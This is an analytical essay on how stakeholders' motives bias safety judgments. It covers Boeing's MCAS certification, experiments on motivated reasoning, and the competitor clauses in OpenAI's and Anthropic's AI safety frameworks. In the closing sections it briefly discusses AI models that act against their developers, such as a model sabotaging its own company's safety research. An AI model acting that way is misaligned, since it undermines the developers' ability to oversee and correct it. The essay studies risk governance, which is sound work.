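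In the document, Boeing made the hazardous rating conditional on "pilot training to recognize the runaway" and on teamwork. Meanwhile, it was working to keep training short and to leave MCAS out of it. On 30 March 2016, the day of the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing also issued a new version of the document that day, with the new limit of 2.5 degrees but the same reaction times, which came from sessions held more than three years before the redesign.

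The simulator sessions were also easier than a real failure. Besides triggering MCAS, a broken angle-of-attack sensor can make the control column shake to warn of a stall and produce false airspeed and altitude readings, all at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would react to MCAS amid these other alarms. Even the ten-second result may therefore have been optimistic for an airline crew.

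Boeing's engineers had further chances to reconsider. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS repeatedly undid a pilot's adjustments to the stabiliser, and the same engineer raised the matter again. When someone asked about faulty sensor readings, a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another colleague wrote that repeated activation was not a safety issue, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. This is roughly what happened on both flights that crashed.

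A review meeting on 22 June 2016 settled the matter. The notes record "no real requirement violation", no need to redesign MCAS for faulty readings and no further flight tests. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. Lion Air crash investigators tested repeated activation in a simulator and found that after two uncorrected activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

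Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react. Leverkuhn had not heard about the test pilot either. Teal was responsible for the whole design, but the engineers reported to the heads of their own specialities. If Teal's account is accurate, this is structural secrecy, because the person who approved the design never learned of a warning in a document that Boeing kept reissuing.

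### The maker as certifier

At least four of the people who wrote, reviewed or received the document were authorized representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check the company's designs on its behalf. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the ten-second result. Boeing found no record of sharing the document, and no rule required it to do so.

The FAA has long relied on this kind of delegation because it lacks the staff and expertise to check everything itself. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated both in the final months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

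Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. The international panel also cited undue pressures on Boeing's certification staff, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The survey didn't measure how often pressure changed a finding, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But such results from a company's own safety checkers are good reason to re-examine their borderline decisions.

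The FAA had similar problems. In a draft survey of its safety staff from February 2020, 43 per cent of respondents said the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34 per cent said fear of retribution was a reason employees did not report safety issues. The survey came after the crashes, so hindsight may have raised both figures.

### Reading the first crash

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A mechanic had fitted a faulty second-hand sensor, and on the next flight MCAS started pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-off switches. They landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about them. MCAS activated more than 20 times before that crew lost control.

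The standard procedure had worked when somebody used it, as a reader who trusted the four-second assumption could point out, but the regular crew had needed a third person to think of it. The National Transportation Safety Board later compared this flight with the two that crashed and found that none of the three crews had reacted as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing and the FAA first responded to the crash by reminding pilots what to do. On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings that could drive the nose down, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS, although the FAA had named it in a draft of the directive before deleting the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

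In December the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was could lead to 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the MAX fleet. It still let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

The estimate did not strictly require the FAA to ground the fleet. If the fleet flew for 40 years and the crashes came at an even rate, there would be one about every 32 months, and the chance of one in the four and a half months between the two accidents would be about 13 per cent. The chance would actually have been lower, because Boeing had delivered only about 250 of the thousands of aircraft on order. An official might have judged a short wait tolerable, though the first crash had come after only 17 months of passenger service, which was some evidence of a higher rate.

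Such an official would have had to defend the wait as a trade-off between the cost of grounding the fleet and the danger to passengers. The FAA instead cited a lack of data. It required proof of danger before it would ground the fleet, as Thiokol's managers had before they would oppose the launch in 1986. A year later, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

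Boeing also conceded little. In a briefing on 17 December, it acknowledged to the FAA that it had not redone its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. But in January 2019 it argued that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid, and proposed that pilots learn about the system from printed material alone, the lowest level of training.

Meanwhile, the FAA was carrying out its first detailed analysis of MCAS. In a draft dated 8 February, its reviewers questioned some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted, including the one about how quickly pilots would react, but they found no breach of the regulations. An FAA employee opened and printed the draft on 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash. Two days later the FAA grounded the MAX, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

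### Drift or deception

Barkett and colleagues treat the MAX as a case of normalization of deviance, in which Boeing's engineers made a series of compromises and judged each one acceptable. This explains the growth of MCAS from a minor system into a powerful one better than it explains the four-second assumption. NASA came to accept O-ring damage after shuttles returned safely with it, but Boeing settled on four seconds before the MAX had flown, so a run of safe flights could not have led its engineers to accept the assumption.

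Motivated reasoning better explains how the slow result became a mere "scenario", and competition had given Boeing a motive. NASA's managers were under pressure from their own launch schedule, but Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival that was taking its customers, and the Southwest contract gave it a financial stake in one particular answer. Nobody mentions cost in the emails about the hazard rating that the committee quotes, though, so the evidence of motive comes from elsewhere in the company.

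Neither explanation covers deception. People whose standards have drifted believe what they say, so they tell outsiders much the same as they tell each other, whereas deception requires a separate account for outsiders. Boeing employees planned something close to this in 2013, when they worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. One of the authorized representatives approved the plan.

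Boeing disputes that this was concealment. It told the committee that its staff had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new, and that FAA personnel had watched the expanded version during test flights. MCAS was also technically part of Speed Trim. But the international panel found that the FAA had received the information in fragments, through groups that were not in touch with one another, and that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the expansion.

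The 2013 notes are evidence that staff wanted MCAS to look less new in order to save money, but not that anyone thought it dangerous. A person can mislead a regulator about how new a system is while believing that it is safe, and that belief may make the deception easier by making it seem harmless. The committee wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had deceived people intentionally or shown poor judgement when it removed MCAS from the manuals and kept the test result to itself.

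Boeing's handling of a cockpit alert is harder to excuse. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. The company decided to put off the repair until 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. Boeing did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it knew that its customers wrongly believed the alert worked.

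In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two of the company's technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements by concealing that MCAS now operated at low speed. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and the department deferred the prosecution.

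Forkner, one of the two pilots, asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual about three hours after managers had approved the redesign. The committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign when he made the request. Prosecutors said he found out that November and kept it from the FAA. In January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document. A jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

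In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal, and the department and Boeing then settled without a plea. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request, which left Boeing with an admission on the record but no conviction.

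## What experiments show about judging evidence with a stake in the answer

Boeing had a reason to prefer the four-second figure, but its records cannot show whether that reason changed how anyone interpreted the simulator result. Psychologists can test for this kind of effect more directly by giving people the same evidence, varying what they stand to gain from it, and comparing their conclusions.

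### Reasoning towards a conclusion

The standard account of motivated reasoning is psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). It distinguishes two goals that people bring to a question. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed.

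According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion become biased as they search their memory for relevant facts and rules, because they find more that support it. They don't notice that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity".

In one experiment that Kunda reviews, researchers led students to believe that introverts do better academically. Extraverted students then rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as extraverts. People also more readily think themselves above average on vague traits than on precisely defined ones. Wishes therefore influence judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous. A developer has far more room for a hopeful interpretation when a model scores four points below a warning threshold than when it plainly completes a dangerous task.

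Reading evidence closely does not prevent the bias. In a 1989 experiment, Kunda and a colleague gave people a detailed report of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease worse, and others read that caffeine slowed the disease. People whose habits made the result unwelcome listed fewer strengths in the study and rated its methods as less sound, even though they had read closely enough to recognise which parts of the method were stronger. A long and technically competent safety report can be biased in the same way.

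Kunda also cites experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when researchers told them, before they saw the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Telling them afterwards made no difference.

### Same evidence, different stakes

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) tested whether people examine bad news harder than good news. In one of their experiments, participants used a strip of paper to test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. The deficiency was fictitious and the strip never changed colour. Some participants believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, while others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who took it as bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. Participants with unwelcome results also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more things in their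 recent routine that might have spoiled it.

Decision Science News describes another experiment in the series, in which participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards from a stack. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for something good.

In both cases, the participants applied different rules for when to stop looking, which can distort a conclusion even if every observation is accurate. Suppose a safety test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five. A company that accepts the first pass but repeats a failed test up to twice will clear the model 49 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent.

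In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to play the plaintiff, who was claiming $100,000, and the other to play the defendant. Before negotiating, both students predicted how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded. They earned money or marks for a close guess, which gave them an incentive to be accurate.

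In 26 of the pairs, the students made their predictions right after reading the file. The plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', a large gap given that the judge awarded $30,560. Thirty-five per cent of these pairs failed to settle in the half-hour allowed, while their legal fees rose.

The students in the other 23 pairs first wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. Their predictions differed by only $4,676, and 4 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap runs from about −$7,000 to $17,000, so the exercise very probably reduced the bias but may not have removed it.

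Warning people about the bias did not help. In earlier experiments, Babcock and colleagues had told the negotiators about it, but the negotiators expected it only in their opponents. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found much the same with law students, who favoured their assigned side within 40 minutes. Reminding them that a prediction calls for a neutral view made no difference. So a developer's assurance that its reviewers know about bias and guard against it is worth little. It would be more useful for the people who want to release the model to write down the best reasons not to.

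Spamann (2024) reports that other researchers replicated the basic result in 2019. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute it to people evaluating information selectively. They also report a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Unlike students arguing over an invented claim, auditors are professionals with a duty to be impartial. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those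 working for the investor. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about four times in a hundred. Years of experience made no difference to the results. The effect is modest, but the client was imaginary and paid the auditors nothing, and they had signed a consent form that included the title "Auditor independence and bias", which could have alerted them to the study's purpose.

These auditors may have been giving the answer a client would want, whatever they privately thought. Moore and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment that separated public advice from private belief, with 112 paid volunteers who were not auditors. The volunteers worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned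 a bonus if it was close to the figure a panel of accounting and finance professors gave.

The panel valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' advisers privately valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated the effect. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, which together account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. In a third, similar experiment, 57 per cent of the advisers bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25 per cent of the figures were that close.

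Even advisers on a flat fee showed the bias, and linking pay to the sale price made no detectable difference. The experiment had only 56 advisers across three pay schemes, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Taking a side was evidently enough to produce the bias, so a developer can't count on removing it by paying its safety staff a fixed salary and giving them no shares.

### Three warning signs

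A small bias in reading each result can decide the outcome when several results point the same way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent probability, before any testing, that a model is dangerous. Testers then find three independent warning signs, each three times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe.

A probability of 10 per cent equals odds of 1 to 9. Each sign should multiply the odds by three, so one sign brings them to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25 per cent. A reader might accept that each sign is slightly worrying but treat it as only 1.2 times likelier if the model is dangerous than if it is safe.

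| Warning signs so far | Fair reader | Discounting reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 12% |
| Two | 50% | 14% |
| Three | 75% | 16% |

If the rule is to stop at 20 per cent, the fair reader stops after one sign. The discounting reader continues after all three and would need five signs to stop, by which time the fair reader's estimate would be 96 per cent.

The discounting reader takes every warning into account but has an excuse for discounting each one: the tester was unusually skilled, the prompt was unrealistic, or ordinary users won't have that tool. The estimate rises by about two points each time, which looks responsible. Colleagues who review only the latest change will find little to object to.

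The gap widens in relative terms if this reader also gives reassuring results their full weight. Suppose the next result is reassuring, and three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. The fair reader's estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 75 to 50 per cent. The discounting reader's falls from 16 to 6 per cent, which is lower than before testing began, even though three of the four results were warnings.

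Discounting evidence is sometimes correct, however. If all three signs come from the same faulty test, together they may be little more informative than one, and the fair estimate stays near 25 per cent. Overlap is a good reason to be cautious about adding results up, but the reader has to apply the same caution to reassuring results.

### Unwelcome or just unlikely?

The main objection to research on motivated reasoning is that people may resist evidence because it conflicts with what they already believe, whatever they want to be true. This can be sensible. If a thermometer in a freezer reads 40°C, the thermometer is probably broken. Edwards and Smith (1996) treat it as widely accepted that people scrutinise arguments more when the arguments conflict with their prior beliefs, and those beliefs alone can explain the extra scrutiny.

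Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) made this objection to experiments on political reasoning. Supporters of rival parties want different things to be true, but they also start with different beliefs. If they disagree about the quality of a study, either difference could be the reason.

The same problem arises with the three warning signs. A reader who starts at 1 per cent and gives every sign its full weight reaches 3 per cent after the first, 8 after the second and 21 after the third. This reader continues after two signs, when someone who started at 10 per cent would already be at 50. An outsider who sees only the decision to continue can't tell whether the reader discounted the signs or started with a lower estimate.

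This objection applies to the saliva test because most participants presumably felt healthy, so a bad result was surprising as well as unwelcome. It also applies to a 1979 experiment on capital punishment, because the researchers chose participants for their existing views. Supporters and opponents each found more fault with a study that contradicted them.

When people are randomly assigned to play the plaintiff or advise the seller, the two sides start with the same beliefs on average, so the role must have caused the gap in their judgments. But the role may not have done this by making people want a particular answer. Moore and his co-authors point out that arguing for one side makes its arguments easier to remember later. The mechanism matters less to someone judging a company's estimate, because the estimate is wrong either way.

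Another approach is to compare people who hold similar beliefs but have different stakes in the answer. In 1987 Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, who presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine, consumption made no difference. It also made no difference among women when the article described the health risks as minor. Prior beliefs about caffeine can't easily explain these results.

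Nobody can randomly assign developers to roles, but an outsider can borrow some of the logic of these experiments. Kunda suggests comparing how people with the same goal respond to evidence with opposite conclusions. An outsider can similarly check whether a company accepted a test when the result was good but questioned the same test when the result was bad. The company may also say that it discounted a warning because danger was unlikely to begin with. That explains very little unless it wrote down the low estimate, with reasons, before the results came in.

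### The developer as advocate

Some AI developers explain why they think a model is safe in a safety case, a structured argument that runs from test results to a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that writing a safety case is itself an example of motivated reasoning. They warn that developers may set out to demonstrate that their system is safe instead of asking whether it is. For instance, developers might test the system's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to bring it out.

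They support this with general psychology, not a study of developers at work. They did ask 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts and estimate how likely various flaws were in a sample safety case. On average, the copies gave a 66 per cent chance that evaluators might bias the tasks under pressure. This is weak evidence, because copies of one model are not independent experts and none of them had watched an evaluation.

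As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues propose several rounds of searching a safety case for "defeaters", their term for doubts that might undermine it. The team that writes the case first attacks its own work, for example by supposing that the case has failed and asking why. Then experts elsewhere in the company, who had no part in writing it, look for further flaws. Finally, outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers do the same. After each round, the developer revises the case and records any doubt it can't resolve. As an example of what outsiders can catch, Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile-defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

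The first round has some experimental support, since it resembles the exercise that helped the business students. For the later rounds, the paper relies on an analogy with a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence roughly cancel out. The valuation experiment supports this rather well, as the two sides' private figures averaged $13.7 million, very close to the panel's $14 million.

But those advisers had read the same documents, and each side had the same number of them. An outside challenger usually sees only what the developer chooses to show, often late and for a short time. A trial also has a judge with no stake in the verdict, whereas a chief executive who wants to launch may be the one weighing objections to the safety case. The advocates can't simply replace the judge either, because Glöckner and Engel found in *Role Induced Bias in Court* that people who had played prosecutor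 or defence counsel still made biased predictions of the ruling after giving up the role.

Small doubts matter here as much as small discounts did in the three-signs example. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, a developer would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each to be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion. With 95 per cent confidence in each, its confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70 per cent. A slightly generous reading of every component can therefore make a weak case look strong.

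### From individuals to companies

The sizes of these effects, such as the gap of eight percentage points between two groups of auditors, cannot be used to predict how far off an AI developer's risk estimate is likely to be. Most of the participants were students or volunteers who spent about an hour on an unfamiliar problem, alone or in small groups. Developers employ specialists who may discuss the same results for weeks and expect to defend their conclusions in public. That could make them more careful, or give them more time to build a persuasive case for what they already wanted to do.

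Employees also choose where they work. Practising lawyers' predictions favour their own side, but Spamann notes that this may be partly because they chose which side to work for. Similarly, people who think AI is fairly safe may be more willing to join a company that builds it. Its staff could then give lower estimates of risk than outsiders do without anyone having distorted the evidence, although a company that relies only on their judgement still gets a one-sided answer.

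People inside a company also have different interests. Members of a safety team may side with caution, much as an adviser sides with a client, and overestimate the danger. The company may still lean towards release if those who favour it have more authority. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) separate the individual and institutional levels in their analysis of accounting scandals. They offer one theory of why professionals often fail to notice that a conflict of interest has compromised them, and another of why such conflicts are so common. Laboratory experiments mostly bear on the individual level. A field experiment that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors comes closer to testing the institutions.

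Perhaps the biggest difference is that participants in a laboratory receive a fixed set of evidence, whereas an AI company helps to create the evidence it judges by choosing which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and what to publish. Drug companies are in a similar position. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported results favourable to the product 27 per cent more often and favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often, and their conclusions were less likely to match their results.

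Part of the difference could be innocent, since companies may pay mainly for trials of products that are likely to work. By the usual measures, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But a company can run a trial impeccably after choosing a weak rival drug to compare its own with, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. A reviewer who checks only whether each published study followed its own protocol would miss both problems.

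## Check the rules: clauses that tie safeguards to what rivals do

Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, a provision that makes a developer's safety obligations depend on what its rivals do. Like any developer, a company with such a clause has to judge how dangerous its own model is. It also has to judge the model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to a world in which other companies' models already exist. Pressure can distort the second judgment as easily as the first, and the evidence for the second is usually thinner, because a company can test its own model for months but knows a rival's safeguards mainly from what the rival publishes.

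A clause can also make a company more honest by letting it keep its risk estimate unchanged and admit that it is releasing a model because of a rival. Without a clause, the company could release the model only by concluding that it was safe enough. Whether a clause is a bad sign depends on how much the company has to show before relying on it, and on whether outsiders would find out that it had.

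### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a field if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

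Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as the framework came out. Critics focused on a line saying OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system. The full text is stricter than that line sounds, because it would not let OpenAI loosen its requirements to match a careless competitor without disclosing the change.

Because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival, two companies with the same clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The one with weaker safeguards could not use the other's as a reason to lower its own. But the least careful company still determines how far the others can go. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100 and OpenAI's score 90. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 40, OpenAI could in principle drop to 41, and if another rival released one at 20, it could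 drop to 21. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides which increases are "meaningful".

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. It could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because the world had already become more dangerous. OpenAI would not have to announce this, since the duty to make a public acknowledgement applies only to adjustments made under the clause. An outsider could look for such a change by comparing the safeguards on a new model with those on an earlier model of similar ability.

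The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, has a simpler test. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures sufficiently minimise that risk. This rule makes no exception for what rivals do, so if OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the older document, it might have trouble justifying the result under the newer one, depending on how it defines "acceptable".

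### Anthropic's conditions for delay

Anthropic's policy had a competitor clause from the start, although many people thought the policy was unconditional. Williams and Freund trace how the clause broadened. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. The second version, from October 2024, required much less. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and it would also press the US government to regulate.

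Anthropic put the clause tying its safeguards to what rivals do in a footnote to its policy. On the policy's first page, the company described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Readers understood this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the new version, it promises to maintain or improve the protections against weapons misuse that it switched on in May 2025, whatever other developers do. It also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. At the higher capability thresholds, these include a "strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and security good enough to stop hostile governments from stealing the model. Anthropic says it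 cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. Williams and Freund point out that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic makes further promises that apply in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
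| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

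A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. So the two promises to delay do not cover a model whose only danger is that it helps people make weapons.

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic therefore has no fixed duty to delay in such a race, whatever it finds in its own model, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause even outside the listed situations. Commercial pressure would probably be at its worst in this case. Anthropic thinks a race like this is likely enough to prepare for, and that was a main reason for the rewrite.

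The two companies also assign the burden of proof in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its safeguards as they are if it cannot confirm how well a rival has protected its model. Under the same uncertainty, Anthropic lacks the clear or strong evidence that would oblige it to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's policy used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals fell short, but now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do well or if the company has a clear lead.

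If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, its Risk Report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a "major role", the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

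This is a real check, and OpenAI's framework has no such requirement for its own clause. But Anthropic's executives decide whether the industry's risk is "high" and whether the comparison played a "major" role. If they call the risk moderate, they need neither the extra analysis nor the extra approval. An executive in a hurry would have a reason to choose the milder description, and ambiguous evidence would usually support either one.

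A reader can check the same two points in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are among the twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first is whether uncertainty about rivals leaves the safeguards in place or removes a reason to delay. The second is whether the company must announce that it is relying on a comparison with rivals.

### No public use so far

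No developer is known to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI had an obvious opportunity in September 2026, when it concluded that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. *Path to Astra* (2026) defends the planned release on the ordinary ground that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and does not cite rivals' actions.

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". The blogger thezvi notes with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 Risk Report covers both absolute and marginal risk. The company rated the risk of deliberate sabotage by its own models as low in absolute terms, so that part of its case did not need a comparison with rivals.

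This is mildly reassuring, but competition may still have affected these decisions. The baseline step in OpenAI's ordinary review leaves little public record. Using the clause would also embarrass OpenAI, because it would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards and explain why a competitor's were worse. A company under pressure would find it easier to conclude that its own safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but they strengthen this temptation by making the clause harder to invoke. Anthropic also removed its most demanding promise before it needed an exception to it.

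### When one more model adds risk

The argument from marginal risk is sound for some dangers but badly wrong for others. Suppose two companies each release a model with an independent 5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent, so the second model adds 4.75 percentage points, almost its full 5. With ten such companies, the chance is about 40 per cent. Even the tenth model adds more than 3 points, so none of these companies can excuse its release by saying that others are already taking the same risk.

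Now suppose the danger comes from a single group that wants to build a weapon and will use whichever model helps it most. One company's model has almost no safeguards and gives the group a 5 per cent chance of success. A second company's model is equally capable but has stronger safeguards, and would give the group a 1 per cent chance. The group uses the first model, so the second adds no risk. If the group tried both and the attempts were independent, the second would add just under 1 percentage point to the group's chance of success. The second company could weaken its safeguards a little without changing the risk much, at least until the first company repaired or withdrew its model.

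This reasoning fails if the second model is more capable. If the unprotected model gives the group a 2 per cent chance of success, and the new model would give it 6 per cent even with somewhat better safeguards, the new model adds 4 percentage points. OpenAI's "High" category is broad enough to include two models this far apart, so the company could truthfully claim to be more protective than its rival while adding a good deal of danger. The condition about overall risk ought to rule this out, but applying it requires OpenAI to compare the models' capabilities as well as their safeguards.

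Misuse for biological weapons comes closest to the case of a single group that picks the least protected model. The fit is imperfect, because a popular product reaches people who would never look for an obscure one. Misuse for hacking is more mixed, because an attacker can choose the least protected model, but two models may find different flaws in the same software, so access to both is more useful than access to either one. Theft is also mixed, because each company with a powerful model gives thieves another target, but they gain little if an equally good model is free to download.

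The risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, mostly adds up across companies. If one company's model sabotages its safety research, another company's model is no less likely to do the same. If the companies train their models in similar ways, the models might tend to fail together. The chance of at least one failure would then be lower than the 9.75 per cent produced by two independent 5 per cent risks, and with perfect overlap it would be 5 per cent. But several models failing at once could well be harder to contain than one, so the overlap shouldn't reassure a company much.

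OpenAI's clause covers all three of its fields, including the use of AI to speed up AI research, without distinguishing dangers that add up from dangers that replace one another. Anthropic's definition has a similar problem, because it describes marginal risk analysis as arguing that Anthropic's own risks are "relatively lower" given those that other systems unavoidably pose. If the existing risk is 20 per cent and a new model poses an independent risk of 5 per cent, going ahead still adds 4 points, even though 5 looks small beside 20. A useful analysis would compare the world with the model to the world without it.

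The baseline for that comparison can also change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, distinguishes between comparing a model to a fixed historical standard and assessing what it adds to the current ecosystem. It considers fixed standards clear and consistent but warns that they could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors are less strict. Both companies use fixed baselines in some of their capability thresholds. OpenAI measures help with known weapons against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measures help with novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

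With a moving baseline, risk can build up through steps that each look small. If every release is allowed to add 2 points to whatever risk exists at the time, ten releases can add 20, and nobody has to approve a 20-point increase. Shuttle reviewers made this mistake when they compared each scorched O-ring with the last one. Several AI companies could make it together if each treats the others' latest models as the baseline.

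### The most optimistic developer goes first

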